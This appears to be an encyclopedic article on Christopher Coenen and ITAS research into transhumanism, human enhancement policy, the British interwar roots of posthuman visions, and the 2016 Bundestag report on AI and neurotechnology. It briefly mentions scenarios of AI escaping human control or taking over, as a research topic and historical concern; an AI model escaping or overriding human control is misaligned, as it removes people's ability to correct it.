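# Christopher Coenen and ITAS research on transhumanism and visions of superintelligence

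## From nanotechnology to human enhancement: the first studies, 2003 to 2009

The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) is part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany. Technology assessment examines the possible social effects of a technology to advise parliaments, governments and the public. ITAS also runs the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which has advised the federal parliament under contract since 1990. ITAS researchers came to transhumanism through work on a TAB report, *Nanotechnologie* (2003) by Paschen, Coenen and colleagues, and further studies followed over the next six years.

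Christopher Coenen, a political scientist, joined ITAS in 2002 and worked in TAB until 2009, according to his ITAS staff page, *Dipl.-Pol. Christopher Coenen*. A biography from the Karlsruhe arts centre ZKM, *Christopher Coenen*, gives 2003 as the year he joined. He now heads a research group on health and the growing role of technology in life, and has been editor-in-chief of the journal *NanoEthics* since 2013.

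Reinhard Heil came to the subject from the University of Darmstadt. Coenen, Schuijff and colleagues (2009) thanked him in *Human Enhancement*, their study for the European Parliament, for commenting on large parts of the draft. In 2010 Coenen and Heil edited a German volume on the enhancement debate with two others. Heil later moved to ITAS, where he has led a project since 2024 on whether AI could escape human control. Coenen is not on the project's team.

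Transhumanism is a worldview and movement for using technology to take humans beyond their present biological limits. Coenen (2014), in *Transhumanism in Emerging Technoscience as a Challenge for the Humanities*, says it originated between 1870 and 1930. He quotes a manifesto from the early 2000s whose signatories hoped to redesign ageing, the limits of the intellect, suffering and "our confinement to the planet earth". A posthuman is a being that has developed so far beyond present humans that it no longer counts as human. Human enhancement usually means using drugs, devices or genetic change to raise human abilities beyond what health requires.

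A superintelligence would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. The singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after. The mathematician and science fiction author Vernor Vinge developed the notion in the 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it. The same school of thought covers both these machines and altered human bodies. In *Konvergierende Technologien und Wissenschaften*, a background paper for TAB, Coenen (2008) used "posthumanism" for the current of thought whose supporters want to create non-human beings cognitively superior to humans. He listed among its preconditions an artificial intelligence that would steer evolution alongside humanity or in its place.

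### The American programme and the European answer

These ideas reached research policy through nanotechnology, the manipulation of structures smaller than about 100 nanometres. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored a workshop on "converging technologies", meaning nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC), which were seen as merging into one field. Mihail Roco, an engineer and leading promoter of nanotechnology, and William Bainbridge, a sociologist of religion, edited the report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002). Its contributors imagined more durable bodies, direct communication between brains, and a "golden age" of world peace and universal prosperity. Some participants took seriously the idea of uploading parts of a personality to a computer.

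Armin Grunwald, the director of ITAS, identified a philosophical assumption behind the merger in a lecture published by the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung. The assumption is that if the world consists of atoms, and events among atoms determine everything else, then technical control of atoms should give control of every higher level, including cells and brains. Grunwald called this a new wave of atomic reductionism.

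Bainbridge held transhumanist views himself, and from 2003 he linked the initiative to the organised movement. Leading transhumanists such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes contributed to its publications. Coenen and colleagues described a meeting of interests and rejected the idea that a small group had captured a government programme. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could advertise its own projects, while the Department of Commerce used the visions in a strategy of "hype and hope". Many observers abroad mistook the initiative for official US policy. Its influence was moderate even at its peak in 2003 and 2004. The military agencies withdrew, the hoped-for funding programme never came, and by 2006 little was heard of the initiative.

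The American visions had their lasting effect in Europe, where a high-level expert group of the European Union responded in 2004 with an agenda called "Converging Technologies for the European Knowledge Society". The group objected to engineering *of* the mind and body, meaning physical alteration, and proposed engineering *for* them, meaning better surroundings and tools. It also added the humanities and social sciences to the list of converging fields. Coenen found that by 2008 convergence had generally led to conferences and studies but little research funding, with the EU as the main exception. He also found that natural scientists seldom used the new vocabulary, although publications in the areas where the four fields overlap had clearly increased over ten years. The American visions therefore seem to have influenced policy advisers' discussions far more than laboratory research.

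### What the Bundestag learned about nanofuturism

TAB began its nanotechnology project in 2001, a year after the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in his essay "Why the future doesn't need us" that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might end humanity. Most of the report dealt with more practical subjects. In the English summary, *Nanotechnology*, Paschen, Coenen and colleagues (2003) covered car tyres, catalysts, solar cells and chips, and reported that Germany supplied over half of public funding for nanotechnology in the EU. Two of the ten chapters discussed long-term visions, which Herbert Paschen, then TAB's director, had decided to keep out of the chapters on the state of the technology.

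Coenen presented and extended this part of the work in a June 2004 article, *Nanofuturismus*. He called a vision "futuristic" if it extended at least one or two decades ahead and included drastic changes in society or in the basis of human existence. The report had separated the visions around the official US nanotechnology initiative from the more extreme ones of the engineer Eric Drexler. Coenen conceded that this distinction was hard to maintain, because officials who distanced themselves from Drexler also promised global abundance, an end to pollution and much longer lives. In a chapter published in 2006, he called the wider current "posthumanist techno-futurism" and traced it through the debates on nanotechnology and converging technologies.

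The report made three modest recommendations to parliament: fund studies of whether Drexler's ideas could work, survey how far they shaped German opinion, and follow the American debate. Coenen saw a problem with the first, because people who could not follow the technical argument might remember only that scientists were taking Drexler seriously.

Politicians took up the theme in May 2004, when the governing Social Democrats and Greens put forward a motion asking the government to include criticism of both hopeful and frightening futuristic visions in its public information on nanotechnology. Opposition speakers also worried that horror stories could hold the technology back. Ten years later Coenen recalled that every party had been more enthusiastic about nanotechnology than the report was, and that several well-known scientists had praised its treatment of visions. He was recalling the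 reception of his own work, but the 2004 motion supports part of his account.

### Vision assessment, worked through on one case

This work used vision assessment, a method that Grunwald in particular had developed shortly before. Researchers using it study what a vision of the future assumes, who promotes it and how it affects the present, leaving aside whether it will come true. They first analyse the vision and then evaluate it. Drexler's "molecular manufacturing" illustrates how the parts of the method work together.

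The analyst first describes the vision. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described molecule-sized robots that would copy themselves and assemble almost anything from common materials, without labour or ecological harm. He expected medicine based on these robots to allow indefinite lifespans from around 2040. The robots could also run out of control and consume everything, the "grey goo" scenario that Joy adopted.

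Drexler assumed that a machine could place molecules precisely and replicate itself, which Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, disputed in a published exchange in 2003. Drexler also relied on very capable artificial intelligence, because his engines were to be thinking machines. Finally, he treated scarcity, illness and death as production problems that a good enough factory would solve. Chemists can test the claim about molecules, but assessing this last assumption requires an argument about why people are poor and what they want from a long life.

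Drexler had founded the Foresight Institute to promote his ideas. His teacher, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, supported him, as did enthusiasts for space colonies, and novelists used his ideas in their fiction. Joy also counts as a promoter because he accepted most of Drexler's forecast, although he drew the opposite conclusion from it. Coenen added that fear of ageing and death seemed to drive the followers, but he offered this as an impression, not a finding.

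Drexler's ideas had some influence on how US officials planned nanotechnology programmes in the 1990s, but a reaction against them followed. Early drafts of the American nanotechnology act of 2003 called for a feasibility study of molecular manufacturing. The final text replaced this with "molecular self-assembly", which made the study pointless, and a business lobbyist welcomed the change. In Britain, a public statement by Prince Charles in 2003 prompted new research projects. But a British survey in 2004 found that the public knew little about nanotechnology and that horror visions had hardly affected its opinions. Officials, lobbyists and researchers were reacting to public fear for which there was little evidence, at least in Britain at that time.

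Coenen later said the nanotechnology work had taught ITAS to avoid the cliché of an irrational public facing a rational science. Science managers had written some of the most fantastic passages. He also complained that the scientific world guards itself against irrational critics of technology but not against salvation stories from enthusiasts.

For the evaluation, Coenen wanted analysts to disenchant such visions without contempt, because good theories have sometimes begun with visions. This method cannot settle whether Drexler or Smalley was right about the chemistry, so the TAB authors also asked for feasibility studies.

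### Nordmann's objection and a reply

According to Coenen, critics of the converging-technologies programme were divided by 2008. Some doubted that the visions were feasible, while others attacked their politics and worldview. Some in the second group accepted the futurists' forecasts. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised this acceptance in *If and Then* (2007).

Nordmann criticized arguments of the form "if brain implants could one day multiply human intelligence, then society must decide who may have them." The first clause is a guess about a technology that nobody has, but the second assumes the implant is a fact that requires a policy, so anyone who still doubts the guess appears to be avoiding an urgent question. Nordmann held that such arguments present remote possibilities and thought experiments as foresight. He also thought they waste ethical concern, which he considered a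 scarce resource, and draw attention away from technologies that are already changing life.

Coenen and colleagues applied Nordmann's objection to a call in *Nature* to let competent adults use drugs to improve their thinking. They argued that the call proposed a new system of governance on thin evidence. The objection only partly fits this case. Ritalin and modafinil existed and healthy people were taking them, so the "if" was how well the drugs worked, not whether they could be made. Nordmann's argument has more force against mind uploading.

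An article from the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German association critical of genetic engineering, makes a serious case for discussing technologies before they exist. At that stage no interests or markets depend on them, so society can shape them more easily. If society waits for certainty, firms will already have invested and users will have formed habits. On this view, the early discussions of converging technologies and human enhancement came at the right time.

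Both sides can be right, because they often have different debates in mind. The reply justifies early debate where a decision is open, such as whether a public agency should fund research on implants for healthy soldiers, but it gives no reason to work out the rights of uploaded minds. Nordmann's objection largely doesn't apply to vision assessment, which studies how people use forecasts now. The point about scarce attention still applies, and Coenen and colleagues admitted that research and public dialogue on far-reaching visions use up resources that more urgent issues may need.

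### The European Parliament study of 2009

The Parliament's advisory body, Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA), commissioned the largest of these early studies. ITAS and the Dutch Rathenau Institute carried it out. Its seven authors were Coenen, Mirjam Schuijff, Martijntje Smits, Pim Klaassen, Leonhard Hennen, Michael Rader and Gregor Wolbring. They held two expert meetings, described in an interim report also titled *Human Enhancement* (Coenen, Schuijff and colleagues, 2008). They tested their proposals at a workshop in the Parliament in February 2009 and finished the manuscript in May.

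The authors defined human enhancement as a modification that aims to improve individual human performance through "science-based or technology-based interventions in the human body". This definition departs from the usual contrast between therapy and enhancement, which is hard to apply to cases like that of the sprinter Oscar Pistorius, who ran on two artificial lower legs. His prostheses compensated for a loss but also raised the question of whether they gave him an advantage. The authors therefore distinguished treatments that only restore or prevent, therapies that also enhance, and enhancements with no therapeutic purpose. They excluded education, exercise, ordinary external tools and any aim of improving the species.

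They judged that most of the devices and drugs under discussion were still therapeutic and often did not bring users up to normal function. They found little evidence that any drug improved thinking in healthy people, and most of it came from people who were short of sleep or under stress. They nevertheless expected better drugs soon, as a by-product of dementia research.

They examined just as carefully who was promoting enhancement. The World Transhumanist Association had only several thousand members, but transhumanist ideas had spread well beyond it. The investor Peter Thiel had given 3.5 million dollars for anti-ageing research, Google had sponsored conferences on the singularity, and NASA had agreed to house Kurzweil's Singularity University. They saw in this an "ideology of extreme progress" with roots in the early twentieth century, when scientists such as J. D. Bernal and J. B. S.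 Haldane were writing. The examples show that these ideas were linked to money and institutions, but not that they changed what any firm or agency decided to build.

For the EU, the authors compared five courses of action.

| Option | What it would involve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Prohibiting every technology that alters "human nature" | Nobody has a workable definition of human nature, and some of the technologies are already in use |
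| Laissez-faire | Leaving the matter to member states, much as in 2009 | Unequal rules, medical tourism, no criteria for EU research money |
| Reasoned pro-enhancement | Funding non-therapeutic research within existing ethical limits | Possible conflict with European values; late side effects; doubtful economic gain |
| Reasoned restrictive | Applying the precautionary principle and asking whether other solutions work better | Needs explicit criteria for each technology; slow to respond if other regions liberalise |
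| Systematic case-by-case | Judging each intervention with experts and the groups it affects | A permanent regulatory apparatus and no general position |

They rejected the ban and laissez-faire and considered the other three options viable. They did not recommend the case-by-case approach, although participants in the Parliament workshop seemed to favour it. They argued instead that any choice required a normative framework that did not yet exist, and proposed a European body to write one: either a temporary committee of the Parliament, like the one on human genetics in 2000, or a working group of the European Commission that included members of parliament. They offered criteria from the philosopher Roberto Mordacci as a starting point. He would permit an enhancement unless it intentionally disfigured the body or narrowed human desire, impaired reason or free choice, or violated equal dignity.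 The proposal is so cautious that it postpones the decision, but it follows from their view that the disagreement was more about values than about devices.

The follow-up that can be traced consists of further advisory work. STOA commissioned *Making Perfect Life*, a study of converging technologies by van Est, Stemerding and colleagues, including Coenen. A post on the European Parliament's *Health and technology in life sciences* (2014) dates it to 2012. In April of that year, Coenen presented the enhancement study again at a workshop in the Parliament, with slides by Coenen, Smits and colleagues (*Human Enhancement Study*, 2012). The programme, STOA's *Human Enhancement* (2012), lists the Conference of European Churches as a partner. EPOCH, an EU-funded research project, adopted the 2009 definition.

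*Concluding Reflections* (2013), the closing chapter of a book published by the churches' commission, records a further dispute over how to define enhancement. The theologian Peter Dabrock warned that definitions that use words such as "normal" or "natural" introduce debatable values without stating them. Coenen and the ethicist Ruud ter Meulen answered that policy needs a usable definition, even if that requires some normative choices. The 2009 wording avoids both words, but its distinction between restoring and enhancing still depends on a judgement about what a body ought to be able to do.

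## Tracing transhumanism to British science in the 1920s

The study for the European Parliament placed the roots of transhumanism in the early twentieth century, and Coenen was already researching them. In March 2009 he and Heil held a workshop in Darmstadt with the philosophers Stefan Gammel and Andreas Woyke on visions of improved humans from about 1880 to 1950. In the introduction to the resulting book, *Die Debatte über »Human Enhancement«* (2010), Coenen, Gammel and colleagues complained that the debate had become more ethical and less historical. People constantly invoked Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* but had only a vague idea of the history behind it. Eugenics and utopian thought, both important in older research, had almost disappeared from the debate.

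Heil's chapter dealt with the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane, J. D. Bernal and Julian Huxley. He argued that the current debate largely repeats ideas they developed between the wars, and that only the social setting and the available technologies have changed. In his chapter, Coenen looked for the sources of their ideas. He gave a fuller history in *Transhumanism and its Genesis* (2014), his longest treatment of the subject in English, and returned to it in "Spotlights on the history of human enhancement discourse" (2023), a chapter in a Routledge handbook.

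### Reade and Wells

Coenen traces transhumanism back to *The Martyrdom of Man* (1872) by Winwood Reade, a writer and explorer of Africa who corresponded with Darwin. The book, a history of the universe and humanity, ends with a forecast. Reade wrote that "these bodies which now we wear belong to the lower animals" and expected science to transform them by means that nobody could yet guess. People would then invent immortality, settle space, and think and feel as one. Although Reade named no technology, Coenen finds the core of modern transhumanism in these pages, including the contempt for the body and the hope that humanity will rule the universe like a god.

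H. G. Wells, who had read Reade, raised the theme with a scientific audience in a lecture at the Royal Institution in 1902. He criticised the philosopher Auguste Comte for being unable to imagine anything higher than humanity. Wells said that nobody had that excuse after Darwin, because "man is not final", and that the most fascinating question was what would come next. He pictured our descendants standing on the Earth as on a footstool and reaching out among the stars.

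Coenen uses Kant's account of the sublime to explain why Darwin made such a difference. In that account, overwhelming nature makes us feel small and then reminds us that our reason stands above it. Geology, astronomy and evolutionary theory had made humans look like a late and minor product of an immense process. Reade and Wells restored human dignity by claiming that humans would direct its next stage.

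### Haldane, Huxley and Bernal

Haldane, a biologist, read his essay *Daedalus* to a Cambridge society in February 1923. He proposed ectogenesis, the conception and growth of children outside the body, and joked that election posters three centuries later would promise voters a prehensile tail for their great-grandchildren. In the early 1930s he explained the purpose of such speculation, writing that pictures of the future are myths but that "myths have a very real influence in the present". ITAS researchers later built vision assessment on much the same premise.

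The best-documented influence of *Daedalus* is on its opponents, who helped keep its ideas in circulation. Aldous Huxley took ectogenesis from it for *Brave New World*, and the Christian writer C. S. Lewis attacked Haldane in his science fiction. According to Coenen, conservative bioethicists still draw on Lewis's essay *The Abolition of Man*.

Julian Huxley, Aldous's brother, was a biologist and the first head of UNESCO. He taught that evolution had become conscious of itself in humans, who therefore had a duty to guide it. In the 1950s he called for a "transhumanism", a name the later movement shares. Heil and Coenen (2013), in *Zukünfte menschlicher Natur*, describe a symposium in the early 1960s at which Huxley and Haldane discussed the biological redesign of humanity with two younger scientists, the geneticists Francis Crick and Joshua Lederberg. However, other people organised transhumanism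 from the 1970s on.

Heil and Coenen consider Bernal the real founder of this way of thinking. A physical scientist and friend of Haldane, he published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* in 1929 in the same popular series as *Daedalus*. Bernal's new idea was that engineers would take over from evolution, while Haldane and Huxley mostly thought in the long time spans of biology, according to an undated talk published by the German media-art organisation Werkleitz. The talk's unnamed speaker describes a career that matches Coenen's.

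### From the damaged body to the collective mind

Bernal begins by imagining a distinguished physiologist who has broken his neck, or whose body has worn out, and who must give up either his body or his life. Bernal thinks the choice is easy because "it is brain that counts". He holds that the person goes on living and thinking if a machine supplies the brain with suitable blood.

Bernal extends this emergency case into a normal course of life. A person starts in an ectogenetic factory and spends 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, with time for dancing, poetry and sex. Surgeons then move the brain into a cylinder and attach artificial limbs and new senses. The "mechanical man" can also operate equipment at a distance. Bernal admits that this being would look monstrous to anyone who had not considered it before, but he calls it the logical continuation of evolution and ordinary humans a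 dead end.

The next step is to connect the brains electrically. They share thoughts, feelings and memories until they work as one compound mind. Each brain still wears out after some centuries, but before it dies it passes nearly all its memories to the others, so the members feel immortal. Some minds specialise in perception and others in keeping the system running, which produces a hierarchy. The compound mind can slow its sense of time until geological change looks like movement.

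In Bernal's vision, artificial parts gradually replace the remaining living tissue. He suggests that consciousness might eventually disappear or dissolve into light. He stops there because "from here it is out of sight".

Some people refuse all this and stay on Earth in a peaceful, old-fashioned utopia. The scientific elite in space secretly supervises them in what Bernal calls a human zoo. It should run so well that the inhabitants never notice they are being observed and experimented on.

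### Two meanings of postbiology

Heil's (2019) distinction between enhancement and postbiology in *Die Verbesserung des Menschen* helps to place this sequence. He defined enhancement as raising human abilities beyond their natural level or adding new ones. He thought most of it still lay in the future, because drugs such as Ritalin keep performance within the human range and only some kinds of doping clearly go beyond it. He rejected the wider definition, popular with advocates, that counts clothing and tools as enhancement. Even if it is human nature to reshape the body, he argued, that removes only one objection to doing so and does not make every intervention harmless.

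Heil uses "postbiology" for leaving the human organism behind, which could happen in two ways. In the first, people may replace their bodies piece by piece or transfer their minds to computers. In the second, humanity may hand evolution over to artificial intelligences it has created, which have superhuman abilities. For the second, Heil cites Vinge, Kurzweil and the mathematician Irving John Good, who argued in the 1960s that an "ultra-intelligent machine" would set off an intelligence explosion and be humanity's last invention. The future Bernal imagined is of the first kind, while the current debate about superintelligence mostly concerns the second.

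| | Bernal, 1929 | Good, Vinge and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the higher intelligence | Living human brains, joined by electrical links | A machine that people build |
| Pace | A long ordinary life, then centuries of gradual change | Vinge: a runaway, perhaps "in the blink of an eye" |
| What survives of human individuals | Memories and feelings pass into the shared mind | Possibly nothing, although Kurzweil also hopes to upload people |
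| Main danger | An elite secretly rules everyone else | Good: the makers may fail to control the machine |
| Unaltered humans | Content inhabitants of a zoo | Vinge: the human era probably ends |
| Final state | Control of the universe, then perhaps light | Kurzweil: a universe filled with intelligence that wakes up |

The closest match is in the last row and in the limit that Bernal and Vinge both place on prediction. The largest difference is in the first row. Bernal's compound mind grows out of people and keeps their memories, so he has little reason to ask whether it will share human aims. Good had to ask because a machine may not share its builders' aims. For the inhabitants of the zoo, the two futures look more alike, since in both a stronger intelligence decides what happens to them.

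Bernal, who knew nothing of computers, imagined a brain separated from its body. The speaker in the Werkleitz transcript goes too far in considering this much the same idea as mind uploading. As Heil points out, uploading requires that consciousness be located in the brain and that it consist of nothing but information. Bernal's cylinder needs only the first assumption, and the second becomes relevant when he replaces the living tissue. Coenen was more careful in *Transhumanism and its Genesis*, writing that Bernal and his circle had anticipated almost everything central to the present movement except the freezing of the dead for later revival, ideas that depend on digital computing, and perhaps Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. The exception for digital computing is important to a history of superintelligence because the tradition Coenen describes included posthuman minds before the computer,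 but the idea of a self-improving machine came later.

### Where Heil and Coenen differ

Heil is particularly interested in the human being as an object of design, which he wrote about in *Designobjekt Mensch*, Göcke and Meier-Hamidi's collection on transhumanism. In the 2013 article, he and Coenen summarised the underlying picture, in which scientists can describe the human being completely, find it deficient and set about extending or replacing it. Heil traces the demand that humans take charge of their own evolution to Julian Huxley in particular, and finds the same demand in the current enhancement debate.

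Coenen and his colleague Heil agree on most of the history but emphasise different parts of it. Heil called the hopes of Bernal, Haldane and Huxley Baconian, after Francis Bacon's seventeenth-century programme of mastering nature through knowledge, a label that stresses their continuity with early modern science. Coenen stresses the break after Darwin and writes far more about empire, religion and the emotional appeal of the visions.

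They also draw different practical conclusions. Heil wanted public discussion to concentrate on technologies that had some chance of being realised, whereas Coenen's approach, like vision assessment, doesn't require an estimate of likelihood. In 2019 Heil described the question of whether conscious AI might take over the world as academic "in the rather bad sense", because it hid the problems of existing systems. He was writing before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use, and he has since led a project on a closely related question.

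### Empire, socialism and eugenics

Coenen calls early transhumanism the project of "an empire to end all empires". Reade treated past conquests, including British ones, as steps towards a human empire over nature. His readers included the colonialist Cecil Rhodes and the Black civil rights leader W. E. B. Du Bois, so the book did not commit its readers to one kind of politics. Wells opposed militarism and wanted experts to run a world state. He also saw the danger in such a plan. In *The First Men in the Moon* (1901), a perfectly rational society mutilates some of its young to fit them for work.

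Haldane and Bernal were communists. They fought the churches and a governing class that they thought did not understand science, and they campaigned for better funding and organisation of research. Coenen credits them with removing the racist remnants from the older visions and with supporting science in the colonies and former colonies. In *The earth as our footstool* (2015), he described the conflict of the time as one of defenders of Christianity and traditional society against "socialist or technocratic" progressives. The word "technocratic" matters because "socialist roots" is accurate for Haldane and Bernal but much less so for Reade, and a scientific elite that keeps the rest of humanity in a zoo is hard to reconcile with equality.

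These authors' collectivism separates them from the technological enthusiasts on the right. The Werkleitz speaker contrasts Bernal's vision of a merged humanity with the Italian Futurists and the German writer Ernst Jünger, who glorified the individual soldier with a hardened, machine-like body. Both camps thought the First World War had discredited the liberal individual.

Coenen concludes that today's enhancement debate still has collectivist foundations, even though its participants speak of individual choice. His article with Heil gives a reason to doubt this. They write that most present-day transhumanists, unlike Bernal, side with "liberal eugenics", in which parents decide for their own children and the state does not intervene. Coenen also writes that the same visions could serve British imperialism, communism and digital capitalism, which suggests that their collectivist origins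 do little to determine their later politics.

Eugenics developed alongside this tradition. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, falling birth rates led many Europeans to fear "race suicide", and they worried most that the poor had more children than the educated. Eugenicists wanted the supposedly fit to have more children and called for segregating or sterilising people they labelled "feebleminded". Heil and Coenen distinguish the two programmes by their aims: eugenicists wanted to bring humans to the best condition that nature allows, while Bernal wanted to leave human nature behind. The distinction is useful, but it fits the ideas better than the people, since Wells held eugenic views and Julian Huxley was a committed eugenicist.

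Coenen has also used this history to attack the bioethicists John Harris and Julian Savulescu. In his other 2014 paper, he accused them of regarding disabled people much as the old eugenicists regarded the "feebleminded". He quoted neither of them, and the only reference he gave for the accusation was the article with Heil, which covers the eugenicists but mentions neither philosopher.

### Bostrom's version, and the question of influence

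Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, traces transhumanism to much older origins in "A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005). He begins with the search for immortality in the *Epic of Gilgamesh* and continues through Renaissance humanism and the Enlightenment to Haldane, Bernal and Huxley. He presents transhumanism as an extension of a general human wish that also inherits the humanist respect for reason and the individual. Coenen begins around 1870, places the movement in a particular time and place, and identifies its political opponents.

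Their disagreement is partly about what counts as transhumanism. Heil and Coenen accept that Bacon and the Enlightenment thinkers hoped for longer lives and better faculties, but say that they had no notion of replacing the body with something better. William Godwin is hard to reconcile with this claim. According to a University of Queensland article (2021), he predicted in 1793 that disease, passion and reproduction would end, leaving an Earth of disembodied beings. But Godwin lacked the evolutionary argument that humanity is a passing stage. The Cambridge historian of political thought Duncan Bell, in *Cosmos-politanism*, also treats the dream as old and the period after Darwin as decisive, giving particular weight to the early twentieth-century union of natural selection with genetics. Coenen therefore has the better case on the starting point, provided that the definition of transhumanism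 includes the evolutionary argument.

Influence is harder to establish. There is good evidence for the early links. Wells read Reade, Haldane and Bernal were friends, and the hero of Wells's 1936 film about the future is modelled on Bernal. The evidence is weaker after 1945. Heil and Coenen write that Bernal's admirers in science and science fiction passed his ideas on by "more or less winding paths", and that the scene of the 1970s followed him "consciously or unknowingly". Coenen says that the tradition had largely been forgotten and survived through "subterranean" channels outside universities. Neither of his 2014 papers quotes Minsky, Moravec or Kurzweil as saying they had read Bernal.

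Similar ideas can also arise without contact. Later authors may draw on the same older source as earlier ones, and Coenen traces both Bernal and Kurzweil to religious hopes about the end of history. They may also reach the same answer by working on the same problem. In 1960 Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word "cyborg" while asking how to adapt the human body to space, where Bernal had placed his mechanical man. Heil quotes their definition but does not derive it from Bernal. Letters, reading lists or early citations from the movement's founders would be better evidence of influence than resemblance. Bostrom's essay can't establish influence either, since members of a movement can choose its predecessors afterwards.

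Heil and Coenen are aware of part of this problem. They call it risky to speak of "predecessors", because the earlier writers worked under different social and technical conditions, but they still consider the continuity real. The texts support a continuity of ideas, but an unbroken line of transmission from Bernal to Silicon Valley remains a plausible conjecture.

### Why technology assessment should study an ideology

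In *Transhumanism in Emerging Technoscience*, the second of the 2014 papers, Coenen argued that technology assessment and the humanities must study transhumanism both as an ideology and as a movement. He thought the ideology needed study because any drug or device can count as "human enhancement" if somebody uses it for that purpose, so the term does not name a group of technologies. The products are connected by a vision of a future society, largely shaped by transhumanists, and a researcher who examines them one at a time will miss it. He did not expect applied ethics to fill this gap, and cited Grunwald's observation that medical ethics concerns healing and that bioethics neglects the social side of enhanced humans.

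The case for studying the movement rests on who had taken up its ideas. Intel called its 2008 developer forum "Countdown to the Singularity", Google had hired Kurzweil, and in 2011 the Russian millionaire Dmitry Itskov founded an initiative to transfer personalities to non-biological carriers. Like the examples in the study for the European Parliament, these show that some powerful people and companies were sympathetic to the ideas, but not that the ideas affected research. Finding such an effect would take the kind of work Coenen asked for.

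He wanted the humanities to correct the belief that transhumanism is an American oddity or foreign to Western thought. He relied on the philosopher Hans Blumenberg, who argued that the idea of progress began as a modest generalisation from real improvements in particular fields, such as astronomy. People overstretched it when they expected it to answer questions about the whole of history that the Christian doctrine of salvation had once answered. A critic who follows this account can accept that medicine progresses and still reject the claim that humanity is destined to fill the universe with intelligence.

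Like vision assessment, this kind of historical work cannot show that a forecast is wrong. Bernal's politics and Catholic childhood, for example, do not affect whether a machine can outthink its makers. But the history is also relevant to technology assessment itself, whose past Coenen called "rather technocratic". A year earlier, he and Heil had pointed out that Wells, Haldane, Huxley and above all Bernal also helped to found modern research policy and the study of science, and that they practised an early form of technology assessment when they examined how science would change warfare. Researchers who treat transhumanism as an ideology will find some of the same faith in expert rule in the history of their own field.

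## Machines, religion and political power: the work of 2016 to 2025

By the mid-2010s, the public debate about transhumanism had shifted from improving bodies to machines that might surpass human intelligence, and research at ITAS gradually followed. In *Technikfolgenabschätzung trifft Anthropologie*, Grunwald counts AI, human enhancement and gene editing among the debates that brought the question of what a human being is into technology assessment. The Bundestag's committee for research and technology assessment asked TAB to examine bodies and machines together, and Kehl and Coenen (2016) presented the results that July in *Technologien und Visionen der Mensch-Maschine-Entgrenzung*. *Entgrenzung*, the dissolving of boundaries, refers here to machines taking over human activities while technology moves into human bodies.

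### The 2016 report to the Bundestag

TAB wanted to know how realistic the leading visions were, so Christoph Kehl and Coenen compared them with the state of research. They drew on four commissioned expert papers. Heil was among those who checked the manuscript.

They divided neurotechnology into devices that stimulate nerves and devices that read their signals. The first kind was already part of routine medicine. Cochlear implants restore some hearing, and deep brain stimulation relieves symptoms of Parkinson's disease, although doctors had seen personality changes in some patients. Devices that read signals were much less developed. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a blurred signal, though it had let severely paralysed patients spell out words. Electrodes inside the brain deliver far better data but usually failed within weeks because the body encapsulated them. The authors saw little benefit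 and real medical risk for healthy people, and expected no justified use within ten years.

Kehl and Coenen expected no commercial breakthrough for at least 20 years for service robots that can cope with a kitchen or a hospital ward. Such robots have to perceive, plan and handle objects at the same time, and nobody knew how to combine these abilities reliably. Commercial success was largely limited to wheeled robots with narrow skills, in surroundings arranged to suit them.

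They used the old distinction between "strong" AI, which would reproduce every aspect of human intelligence, including consciousness, free will and emotion, and "weak" AI, which solves particular problems. They classed all existing successes as weak, including AlphaGo, the program that had beaten one of the world's best Go players in March 2016. They called a takeover by artificial intelligences negligible for the time being and found no signs of a coming intelligence explosion. The English abstract, *Technologies and visions of the blurring of boundaries between humans and machines* (2016), goes further and calls such an explosion unlikely in the foreseeable future.

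Progress in AI has since overtaken several of these judgements.

| Judgement in 2016 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI's successes are specialised programs with no general intelligence | Overtaken: a single model can translate, write software, prove theorems and finish tasks that take a skilled person a day |
| Learning systems have little autonomy and mostly succeed where experts have prepared the data | Largely overtaken for software: models learn from vast collections of raw text and images, and work as agents |
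| General intelligence and self-awareness may require a body that interacts with the world | Weakened for intelligence, since models acquired broad abilities without a body; undecided for self-awareness |
| No commercial breakthrough for everyday service robots for at least 20 years | Open until 2036 |

Part of the mistake came from defining strong AI in a way that tied general ability to consciousness, so that doubts about conscious machines also looked like doubts about very capable ones. But a program that plans better than its users can do great good or harm whether or not it is conscious. Kehl and Coenen did qualify their verdict by saying that work on strong AI would remain a kind of thought experiment as long as no breakthrough justified the visions. That breakthrough has come for general ability, if not for consciousness.

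Their caution about enhanced bodies has lasted better. In an interview with Gunkel and Stoff (2024), *Geteilte Körperlichkeit und verteilte Körperlichkeit*, Coenen said that very little non-therapeutic enhancement was possible and that drugs meant to improve thinking worked no better, or only slightly better, than caffeine. He was then completing *FUTUREBODY*, an ITAS project he coordinated from 2018 to 2022 with partners in Calgary, Freiburg and Vienna. The project studied how neurotechnology might change the human body, using philosophy, vision assessment, case studies of cochlear implants and neurostimulation, and work with artists.

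### Who put superintelligence on the agenda

Kehl and Coenen thought that the debate about superintelligence made little sense without considering its promoters, so they traced how it had reached the newspapers. In spring 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell published an article warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might prove to be humanity's greatest mistake. The article came out in the week that *Transcendence*, a film about an uploaded scientist, reached cinemas. The scientists complained that only four small institutes were seriously studying the problem: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Peter Thiel later gave similar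 warnings.

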